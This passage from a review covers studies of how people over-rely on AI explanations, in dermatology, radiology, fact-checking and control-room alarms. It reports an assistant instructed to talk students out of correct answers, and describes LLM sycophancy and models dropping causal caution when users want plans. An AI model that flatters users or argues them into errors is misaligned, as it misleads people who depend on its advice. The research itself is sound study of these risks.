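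Students' knowledge of the assistant's record also mattered. Among those who were told the answer after each question, 67% abandoned their correct answer after a conversation with an assistant that had been right four times, compared with 21% when the assistant had been wrong four times. Without that feedback, students could not tell a reliable assistant from an unreliable one by its arguments alone. The figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

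### Lay people and skin lesions

Unlike an ordinary assistant, GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 had instructions to persuade. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested explanations produced without such instructions. They asked 623 lay people to decide whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images with and without AI. An image-recognition model made the predictions, and the researchers chose the images so that everyone saw ten correct predictions and two wrong ones.

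Some participants saw only the prediction and the model's confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the regions that influenced the model, a set of similar images with the same label, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images. GPT-4V explained predictions that the diagnostic model had already made, so the experiment separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction.

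| What accompanied the prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

These figures come from the preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the final version under a new title on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same figures (13.4, 21.1 and 14.6) from the journal version.

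Compared with a prediction alone, the LLM explanation made both the gain and the loss about one and a half times as large, which suggests that people simply followed the prediction more often. An explanation that helped them judge the prediction would have increased the gain and reduced the loss. The increase in the loss was statistically significant, though not by a wide margin (p = 0.035).

The LLM explanation still produced the best average, because the AI was wrong on only two images in 12. On these figures, the explanation would keep its advantage over a prediction alone until the AI was wrong about 42% of the time. But although missing a melanoma can be fatal, most of the improvement with AI came from recognising harmless moles, which saves people worry and a clinic visit.

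One of the preprint's examples helps explain why lay people missed the errors. The image model classified an unusual but benign mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but benign moles of this type can also be irregular. GPT-4V seldom described a feature that was absent, but it often cited features that were only partly present or hard to see. Someone who compared the explanation with the photograph could therefore find the feature it described and take this as confirmation of the diagnosis, without checking whether the feature justified it.

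### Did the physicians really resist?

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. The AI's predictions were right about 79% of the time. Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, whereas a lay person may use the same explanation to form an opinion.

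The physicians' accuracy is limited evidence that they resisted the wrong advice, because it had little room to fall. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Wrong advice can lower accuracy only on cases that the physician would otherwise have got right, so the largest possible fall was about 11 or 12 points. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would not have changed the accuracy figure.

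To test the role of expertise more directly, the researchers gave 320 medical students the same task. They classified participants as "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right, and found more of them among the students than among the physicians. But someone with an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each case would get two cases wrong 78% of the time without seeing any AI advice. People who know less are therefore more likely to be classified as deferential, however little they trust the AI. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants had performed worse before they saw the AI's advice.

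*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were always correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The suggestions were only categories, so radiologists can be badly misled without any fluent explanation. The review calls it plausible that fluent text makes the problem worse, but found no study that had tested this directly.

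Even on average, Xu's physicians did not clearly do better with LLM explanations than with bare predictions. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with an explanation and by 25.8 with a bare prediction, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the explanations did bring their confidence closer to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. That could help in a clinic, because a physician who knows which diagnoses are uncertain can order another test.

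### Seeing the advice first

Xu and colleagues also compared having participants judge each image before seeing the advice with showing them the advice first. In the advice-first condition, participants made a decision and then reconsidered each image with the advice hidden. The order made no difference to final accuracy in either population.

But both lay people and physicians made more mistakes when the AI was wrong if they saw its advice first. Their overall accuracy was the same in either order, so they presumably also did slightly better with advice first when the AI was right. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 percentage points higher with advice first, but the difference was not statistically significant. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, for those who received LLM explanations. The 153 physicians were spread over eight combinations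 of order and explanation, so that increase is about four people.

The evidence for the order effect in physicians therefore comes from a small sample, although it agrees with the anchoring seen in the flight-planning experiment. Early advice can still help diagnosis overall. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. A hospital that asks physicians to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's advice can expect them to catch more of its errors but also to reject more of its good advice.

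### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

Other researchers found that a longer explanation helped experts. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested 101 radiologists in the United States, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or more scans, which gave 2,020 assessments in all. A control group had no LLM support. The others received one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

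- The standard output gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation.
- The list gave five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a brief comment on each.
- The step-by-step output gave one diagnosis and the reasoning that led to it.

The researchers did not correct the mistakes GPT-4 made. The lower figures in the last column are for cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct but its diagnosis was wrong. The step-by-step output included no such cases.

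| Output | Cases GPT-4 got right, of 20 | Accuracy compared with no support | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists gave too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15 | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0% or 30.6% |
| List of five | 13 in first place, 16 anywhere | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3% or 80.0% |
| Step-by-step | 16 | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Showing radiologists a list of five diagnoses did not reliably lead them to compare the options, which bears on the suggestion by Smith and colleagues that a flight-planning tool should show several routes. The list contained the right diagnosis in 16 of the 20 cases, as many as the step-by-step output got right. But when GPT-4 put a wrong diagnosis first, most radiologists gave that diagnosis too. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can also look complete, so readers stop thinking of diagnoses that are not on it. The order may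 matter as well, because a ranked list still recommends an answer, unlike the set of routes that Smith and colleagues proposed.

Spitzer and colleagues attribute the success of the step-by-step output to its transparent reasoning, which they think helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors. The last column supports this only when the step-by-step output is compared with the list. Radiologists with the step-by-step output gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time, no better than with the standard output. They followed its correct diagnoses a little more often, between 91% and 94% of the time compared with 81% to 90%. On these figures, the reasoning helped radiologists accept correct advice but not reject wrong advice. It did not make wrong advice more persuasive either, which is a better result than Xu found in lay people.

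### Better explanations or better answers?

Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It got 16 of 20 cases right, compared with 15 for the standard output, so the radiologists who saw the reasoning also had slightly better advice. That one extra case could account for much of the step-by-step output's 7.2-point advantage over the standard one. If 90% of radiologists followed the correct answer and none would have found it otherwise, the case alone would add 4.5 points.

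Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the output format from the effect of GPT-4's correctness. When they controlled statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did better than the others. But when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in every format, the step-by-step output had no significant advantage. Participants' accuracy on those cases was 77.6% with no support, 89.6% with the standard output, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers point out that this comparison leaves out the cases in which support made the most difference.

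It is therefore uncertain how much of the benefit came from the explanation. The experiment is better evidence that hospitals should care how their staff prompt an LLM, since the prompt affects both the answer and how people use it. GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any group of radiologists, so a radiologist who copied every answer would have beaten every group's average without trying to catch errors.

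The comparison of how often radiologists followed wrong advice has a similar weakness. GPT-4 made only four errors with step-by-step reasoning and five with the standard output, and the first entry on its list was wrong seven times. The errors were not all on the same cases, and one or two convincing ones could have considerably raised the rate at which radiologists followed wrong advice from the list.

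### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

An LLM can also cite sources, which ought to make its answers easier to check because the reader can compare them with text the model did not write. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a system that searched dermatology guidelines and textbooks and showed the passages behind its answer. For each of 16 questions, 46 physicians gave an answer, saw the system's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the system's answer, and could then change their own answer.

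Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When they had been right and the system was wrong, they kept their own answer in 31 of 48 cases, or 64.6%. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the sources supported the system's answer, but in only eight of the 23 where at least one source seemed to.

*Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises work by Kim and colleagues that seems to point the other way. They found that explanations can increase reliance on LLM answers, while sources can help people reject wrong ones. The split explains this finding, because people can see the error when a source plainly fails to support an answer but may miss it when the source covers the right disease and stops short of proving the answer.

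Chanda and colleagues can't show that the sources changed anyone's mind. The physicians rated the sources after seeing the system's answer and just before deciding whether to revise their own. A physician who already found the answer convincing would be more likely to judge that the passage supported it. The researchers acknowledge that these estimates are observational and imprecise, and they propose an experiment that separately varies the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citation.

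### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how the wrong advice arose.

| Study | Who received the advice | Model that wrote it | Where the errors came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi | AI-trained physicians | GPT-4o | The researchers planted them |
| Xu | Lay people, primary care physicians, medical students | GPT-4V | The image model's own errors |
| Spitzer | Radiologists | GPT-4 | GPT-4's own errors |
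| Chanda | Physicians in dermatology | Llama-4 Scout | The system's own errors |
| Jones | Students and online participants | GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 | The researchers assigned the false answer |

A planted error can overturn a correct judgement because it can appear in a case that the model and most physicians would have got right. A model's own errors tend to occur in difficult cases, where people are often wrong anyway. For example, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists used an AI that classified tissue images. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assessments, and the final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of those 120. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, and in only 12 had the pathologist changed from a correct diagnosis.

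Spitzer's figures for wrong advice count matches of this kind, so they include radiologists who would have made the same mistake alone, and they overestimate how often GPT-4 misled anyone. Qazi's trial estimates how much damage wrong advice does in cases that physicians can solve, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens in practice.

Expertise protects people when it gives them something to compare the explanation with. Jones's participants, who had no medical training, show this. In one experiment, students' confidence on the last question averaged only 21%, and the assistant persuaded 79% of them. When their confidence averaged 95%, it persuaded 42% in conversations. The same radiologist could therefore be easier to mislead about a rare tumour than about a familiar fracture.

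How useful that knowledge is depends on the task. The radiologists in Spitzer's study could compare each step of the reasoning with the scan. Lay people in Xu's study could find an asymmetric edge in a photograph but could not tell whether it meant cancer. The physicians in Xu's study had no medical history and could not examine the patient, so they lacked much of the evidence they would normally use to test a suggestion.

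### Newer models and real clinics

GPT-4, GPT-4V and GPT-4o were several generations old by the end of 2026, and few results come from later models. Jones and colleagues used GPT-5, but instructed it to persuade. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 to 72 physicians with AI training, in a trial designed to test a countermeasure.

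A more accurate model gives wrong advice less often, but people may be more likely to follow it when it does. Jones's results with feedback suggest this, since students abandoned a correct answer about three times as often for an assistant with a good record. The net effect could still be an improvement. If a model is wrong in 20% of cases and misleads the user in 30% of those, it misleads them in 6% of all cases. A better model that is wrong in 5% of cases and misleads the user in 67% of those would mislead them in about 3% of all cases. However, the remaining errors would be harder to catch, so a hospital could rely less on its physicians to catch them.

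Nearly all these experiments used written cases or photographs, with no patient and no consequences. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics. To check whether physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments, the researchers used a computer classifier, which could not reliably distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. They consider this compelling evidence that physicians were not simply adopting its output. But the test compared whole sets of notes, without separating out the patients the chatbot had assessed wrongly. If its assessments were usually right, copied notes could look much like what physicians would have written anyway.

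## What makes an AI explanation persuasive when it is wrong

In Xu's dermatology experiment, lay people followed an AI's prediction more often when an LLM explained it, whether the prediction was right or wrong. The explanations were fluent and detailed, and they pointed to features in the photograph, so the experiment can't show which of these qualities persuaded people. Other researchers have varied some of these qualities one at a time. Some of these researchers measured how much people trusted or believed an answer, while others measured what people then decided, and the two do not always change together.

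### Length and detail

An LLM that answers a multiple-choice question assigns a probability to each option, and the probability of the option it picks measures its confidence. Users rarely see this number and have to judge the answer from the explanation. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how far users' confidence in an answer differs from the model's. They gave 301 people 40 questions each, with answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They chose the questions so that the models had high confidence in some answers and low confidence in others.

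Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations generally overestimated the accuracy of the answers. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one 75 to 78% of the time, while participants' confidence was higher for it only 59 or 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The explanations did not convey useful information the models had about which answers were doubtful.

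In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanation. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words. Participants believed long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare answers. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare answers, a difference that could easily be chance.

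Steyvers and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two reasons why LLM explanations sound more certain than the model's confidence justifies. Developers train LLMs partly on people's choices between pairs of responses, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed ones. An LLM also generates text in sequence, so once it has stated an answer, the most probable continuation is an argument for that answer.

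### Stated confidence

The same experiment varied how confident the LLM's answers sounded. Participants believed an answer least when it began with "I am not sure", more when the wording was "somewhat sure", and most when it was "sure". A simple remedy might be to make the wording match the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the responses where the two happened to match. Participants' confidence then tracked the models' accuracy more closely.

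Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They chose the LLM's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in only 33% of cases, compared with 39% for the LLM on the same questions. Most of them lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A plant operator who doubts a diagnosis may be better placed, because they can send someone to look at the pump.

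*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions with an LLM's help. First-person hedges from the LLM, like the one in the title, reduced over-reliance and made participants' answers more accurate.

Hedges can make an AI's errors less persuasive, but misplaced hedges can also lead people to reject correct statements. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges added to an AI's turns in a joint task. When the researchers used the correct answers to hedge only wrong turns, people's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. The researchers then placed hedges according to the AI's own uncertainty, which put 29 on wrong turns and 13 on correct ones. Acceptance of the hedged wrong turns fell from 57% to 41%, which could be chance,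 while acceptance of the hedged correct turns fell from 87% to 49%. At those rates, someone who judged all 42 hedged turns would accept about five fewer errors and about five fewer correct statements. Acceptance of errors without a hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people took the missing hedge as reassurance, much as they do a silent alarm.

More precise signals of uncertainty can make people rely on an AI more. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty word by word led people to agree with an LLM more often, and that marking the uncertainty of the relations stated in an answer led them to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. People may have taken the markings as a sign that someone had already checked the answer.

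LLMs seldom express doubt unless prompted. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews findings that they favour decisive answers. In a 2023 study it cites, LLMs stated an average confidence of 94%, whatever the quality of their explanations. Newer models may do better.

### Ease of reading and a trustworthy manner

People use ease of reading as a cue to quality. In experiments published in 2006, the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer found that readers rated authors as less intelligent when their writing was needlessly complicated. There is little direct evidence on whether this holds for LLM explanations, because a more readable explanation usually differs in content as well.

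The self-diagnosis experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues held the content constant, but it tested speech rather than prose. The researchers recorded each recommendation in two synthetic voices, one with audible breaths and hesitations and the other flat and mechanical. Participants rated the human-like voice as warmer and more trustworthy, though no more competent. But the voice made no detectable difference to how often they changed their diagnosis, how confident they were or how long they took. Trust ratings alone would therefore have been a poor guide to whether participants followed the advice. Both voices sounded fairly artificial, so a more convincing one might have had an effect.

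### When an explanation makes an answer easy to check

If wording alone can make people believe an answer, an explanation needs to do something else to help them reject a wrong one. The debate over what that is began with *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021). In the study, people classified beer and book reviews as positive or negative, or answered law-school admission questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted words in a review or gave a short argument for the answer.

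On beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the AI alone was 84% accurate. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. On both the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. An expert had written a supporting argument for every option in the law-school questions, so participants could read a competent argument for a wrong answer.

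When the AI was wrong about the book reviews, however, explanations improved performance by 5% compared with showing only the AI's confidence. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, and the researchers suspect that seeing such clear errors made participants more cautious.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit, so an explanation reduces over-reliance only if checking takes much less effort than solving the problem alone. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* reports five studies with 731 participants in total. In most of the studies, participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which went through a wall whenever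 the AI was wrong.

Explanations that highlighted the path through the maze reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which took the most effort to solve unaided, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information but did no better than the answer alone, because participants had to trace each step themselves. Over-reliance also fell when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

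The rule for when a check is worthwhile accounts for this pattern. Suppose that a wrong answer is as bad for a participant as two minutes of effort, and that a check always finds the error. If the AI is wrong one time in five, a check is worthwhile when it takes less than 24 seconds. A small maze might take 15 seconds to solve, so people check with or without a highlighted path. A large one might take three minutes to solve, a minute to check from written directions and 20 seconds to check from a highlighted path, so only the path makes checking worthwhile. These times are invented, but their order from shortest to longest follows the experiment.

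In another version, the part of the path beyond the wall turned blue, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. The easy-to-read explanation protected them because it exposed the error. An LLM's case for a wrong diagnosis may be just as easy to read but contain nothing that exposes the error.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) extended the argument to the wider literature. Fok and Weld listed 29 experimental tasks and judged whether the explanation in each let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where it did, people using the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified the tasks, which may have made the pattern look cleaner than it is.

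Their account also explains why so many explanations fail. Most describe how the AI reached its answer, for example by listing the factors it weighted most heavily, which doesn't establish whether the answer is true. Quoting a sentence from a trusted source that states the answer does establish this. Even a good format may let people confirm an answer but not refute it. If an AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, the route is wrong, but the maze may still have an exit. Many medical judgements can't be checked quickly.

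### Evidence beside the explanation

Fact-checking is a harder test than a maze, because people have to interpret the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people judged an AI's verdicts on eight claims, half of which it got wrong. For each claim, they could open two evidence documents in the same window, and they chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. One group saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage. A second also saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of what made the AI more or less certain.

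| Explanation | Used a correct verdict | Used a wrong verdict | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Of the AI's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The differences in how often people used the verdicts could be due to chance. The verification account predicts little difference, because every group could already check a verdict with a click or two and the explanations made checking barely easier. People opened less evidence when they had explanations, but this apparently did no harm here, perhaps because the explanations quoted the documents and participants could compare the two. An explanation that quoted selectively might do more harm, since fewer readers would open the document that contradicted it.

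The experiment had no group without evidence, so it can't show how many errors the evidence prevented. People could also avoid using a wrong verdict by choosing more research, without finding anything wrong with the verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which reports ten experiments on checking AI-written sentences, offers a more direct comparison. People over-relied on the assistant when it added its own verdict and a confidence score to search results and extracts from the evidence, but not when it showed only the results and extracts.

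Like length, statistics and sources can persuade people who don't check them. Warren and colleagues note that participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), where sources helped people reject wrong answers, clicked on a source only 22 to 28% of the time. The presence of a respectable source may therefore have affected people who never read it. In Warren's own study, participants did not know who had written the documents, and some treated the presence of statistics as a sign of reliability.

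Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had judged well. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to give further results from the same experiment, reports that average confidence was between 5.6 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale in every group, whether the AI was right or wrong. Warren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between trust in the system and use of its verdicts, but they also report negative correlations within all three groups. These results are unlikely to both be right because the groups differed so little, so it is unclear whether participants who trusted the system more used its verdicts more or less.

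### Agreement with the user's own view

An explanation may also persuade because it supports what the user already thinks. When a recommendation matched their own diagnosis, participants in the self-diagnosis experiment raised their confidence from 4.46 to 5.42 on a seven-point scale and made their final choice in about 2.6 seconds, compared with about 4.7 seconds when it contradicted them. After a contradiction, those who kept their diagnosis lost only 0.36 points of confidence, and those who switched were slightly more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one.

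Röthlingshöfer and colleagues wrote a short, plausible explanation for every option and had the system agree with each participant in exactly half the cases, whatever they chose. Its agreement therefore carried no information, but participants had no way of knowing this. The study illustrates the risk of an assistant whose agreement depends on the user's opinion instead of the facts.

LLMs tend to agree with their users, which is called sycophancy. The usual explanation is that they are trained to earn high ratings from people, who tend to rate a response more highly when it matches their own view.

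Sycophancy makes an assistant's agreement weaker evidence that the operator is right. Suppose a fault has two possible causes, and an operator's first guess is right 60% of the time. If an independent assistant that is right 80% of the time agrees, the probability that the operator is right rises to 86%. If the assistant echoes the operator in half of all cases and judges independently in the rest, its agreement raises the probability only to 69%. If it always echoes the operator, the probability stays at 60%. The assistant's explanation could read equally well in all three cases.

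An LLM can also go along with a user's purpose even when the user has stated no opinion. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four LLMs (two Claude models, GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) business data in which two things occurred together but nothing established that one caused the other. When prompted for academic scrutiny, the models declined to claim a cause in 92 to 100% of responses, but when prompted for practical advice, they declined in only 7 to 18%. When asked to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships, every model became cautious again in at least 71% of cases.

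The models could evidently recognise the problem but didn't mention it when the user wanted a plan. Some of the drop may be due to the different question, since a manager who asks for a plan has not asked for a review of the evidence. The effect could still be serious for an operator, who might ask how to clear a blocked filter and get good instructions without a warning that the blockage is unconfirmed.

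### When the assistant relies on the same tool

An assistant that explains an alarm usually receives the alarm as part of its input, so its explanation is a second opinion only if it checks the alarm rather than just building on it. *Trusting the Tool*, published in October 2026, tested this with LLMs that audit code for security flaws. The LLMs received notes in the style of a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes were true, while others were false assurances that a missing safety check was present or false alarms that an existing check was missing. The LLMs also had the code, so they could have refuted either kind of false note.

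False assurances did more harm than false alarms. A DeepSeek model found 75% of vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances about the same functions. Four of seven other models, tested later, detected significantly fewer flaws with false assurances, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 configurations tested, and sometimes raised it, because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. The DeepSeek model disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances.

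When asked to check each claim separately, the model refuted 76% of the claims in the false assurances and 79% of those in the false alarms. It could have caught most of the false assurances but had not checked them, much as people often don't check when an alarm is silent. Running the separate check first and showing the model which notes the code contradicted raised its accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% on new code. A second model improved less, and its improvement could be due to chance.

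The LLMs in this experiment readily checked alarms, but they could read the code that the alarms were about. A control-room assistant that receives an alarm and the sensor reading behind it has nothing comparable to check against. It may also receive assurances, such as a status flag that marks a faulty sensor's signal as good, and the experiment suggests that it would often accept them.

### One faulty flow meter, two agreeing accounts

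Suppose cooling water reaches a compressor through a pipe with a filter and a flow meter, and a low-flow alarm sounds. According to the plant's records, the flow has really dropped in 40% of such alarms, and in the other 60% deposits have made the meter read low.

An operator asks an AI assistant whether a filter is blocked. The assistant replies that it probably is, because the flow has fallen by a third in ten minutes, the calculated cooling has fallen with it, and a gradual decline is typical of a blocked filter. All three reasons depend on the flow meter, so they are not independent evidence. The question also mentioned a blocked filter, so the operator's suspicion may have shaped the reply.

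If the assistant would have written the same reply whether the meter was right or wrong, the reply is not evidence either way, and neither is a second screen running the same calculation. The probability of low flow stays at 40%, but an operator who mistakes the assistant for an independent adviser that is right 90% of the time would raise it to 86%.

The operator then checks the compressor's oil temperature, which a separate sensor measures, and finds it steady. Suppose the temperature would be steady in only 10% of cases where the flow had really dropped, but in 95% of cases where the meter was faulty.

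| What the operator has seen | Probability of low flow | If the operator counts the assistant as independent |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm | 40% | 40% |
| The alarm and the explanation | 40% | 86% |
| Both, and a steady oil temperature | 7% | 39% |

The operator in the last column has checked the right instrument and interpreted it correctly, but still thinks low flow is more than five times as likely as it is. Opening up the compressor's cooling line would then seem reasonable, even though the operator should clean the meter first.

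The assistant's reply would have been stronger evidence if it had also used the pump's motor current, which is measured by another sensor and changes with the flow. The assistant's stated confidence would not show whether it had used a second sensor, because that confidence could rest on the same bad reading. A list of the instruments it used would show this, as long as the list came from the software's record of the data it retrieved and not from the LLM's account of its reasoning.

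## Measures against over-reliance and how well they work

A record of the instruments behind a diagnosis changes the advice an operator receives. Designers and employers can also change when the operator sees the advice, what they have practised beforehand and who else looks at the evidence. Microsoft (2024), which sells AI assistants, reviewed about 50 papers and reported that explanations designed to aid checking, first-person expressions of uncertainty and an AI's criticism of its own answers help reduce over-reliance. Results with older decision aids are poorer. In 2017, Lyell and colleagues judged that measures against automation bias, including training about the bias and prompts to verify, had so far had little success.

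Few of the experiments below report both how much wrong advice people accepted and how much good advice they rejected.

### Describing the problem instead of ordering a response

Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can both cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift, but they call for nearly opposite responses from the pilot. A status display shows where the ice is and leaves the response to the pilot, while a command display shows what to do. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested both displays with 27 commercial pilots. Nine had the status display, nine the command display and nine no aid. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator, 16 of them with ice, and the aid was right 70% of the time.

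Pilots did better with either display than with no aid when the information was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate. The harm was greatest with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Pilots stalled in 30% of cases without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. If those rates held, an aid that was right 70% of the time would raise the stall rate to about 39%. It would have to be right about 83% of the time to keep the rate from rising above 30%.

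Sarter and Schroeder recommend status displays in high-risk work unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable. With a status display, the pilot has to work out the response, which takes time and knowledge. Sarter's team therefore thought commands could be useful when both a pilot must act at once, for example in a stall, and a wrong action would not be disastrous.

If a status display wrongly indicates that the ice is on the tail, the pilot will choose the wrong response even without a command. This design therefore makes wrong advice less harmful but no easier to detect.

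### Grading alarms and stating probabilities

An alarm with one threshold gives the same signal for a reading just over the limit and one far beyond it. In 1988, Robert Sorkin and colleagues proposed an alarm whose signal depends on how likely the fault is. The designer of the control-room alarm in the Bayes' rule example could keep its threshold for an amber alert and add the example's higher threshold for a red one.

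| Alert | True, of 100 faults | False, of 9,900 normal readings | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Red | 80 | about 71 | 53% |
| Amber | 15 | about 424 | 3% |

With the same sensor, the operator now has about 151 alerts that deserve an immediate response and 439 that can wait for a quick check. The change requires little beyond choosing the thresholds and teaching operators what the colours mean.

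The weakness of the graded alarm is its amber alerts, which are nearly all false but include 15 of the 100 faults. In Manzey's alarm experiments, participants ignored most alerts that were this often false when they had no way to check them, but checked most of them when doing so took only a few seconds. Amber alerts are therefore useful only if operators have a quick way to check them. Otherwise, operators may learn to treat amber as a sign that nothing is wrong, and the graded alarm would then in effect miss 20 of the 100 faults, compared with five for the original alarm.

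In *Supporting trust calibration and the effective use of decision aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave some pilots a continuously updated display of the confidence of a decision aid for icing, while others knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The pilots with the updated display were better at judging how much to trust the aid.

The confidence percentage shown with a diagnosis is useful only if it is calibrated, and checking that means comparing diagnoses with what happened. A plant would need the outcomes of roughly 85 diagnoses marked 70% to tell whether they are right 70% of the time or only 60%. For a rare fault, collecting that many could take decades, and until then operators would see an equally precise percentage that had not been checked.

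### Several diagnoses on one screen

A display can also name more than one possible cause. The evidence that this helps is mixed at best, since most radiologists in Spitzer's experiment followed a ranked list when its first entry was wrong. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, propose a more elaborate design for control rooms, where operators facing an abnormal event must choose the right procedure from a large set.

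Their screen shows the most likely plant state and the number of its procedure in a yellow panel. When the operator selects this panel, the other candidates appear with the AI's confidence in each. A diagram colours the plant's systems by how much they contributed to the diagnosis, and another panel shows the time left before the reactor shuts down automatically. A verification panel lists the conditions for entering the procedure, marks each one true or false, and shows a warning if the software detects a possible sensor fault. The operator can select any item to see the readings and trends behind it.

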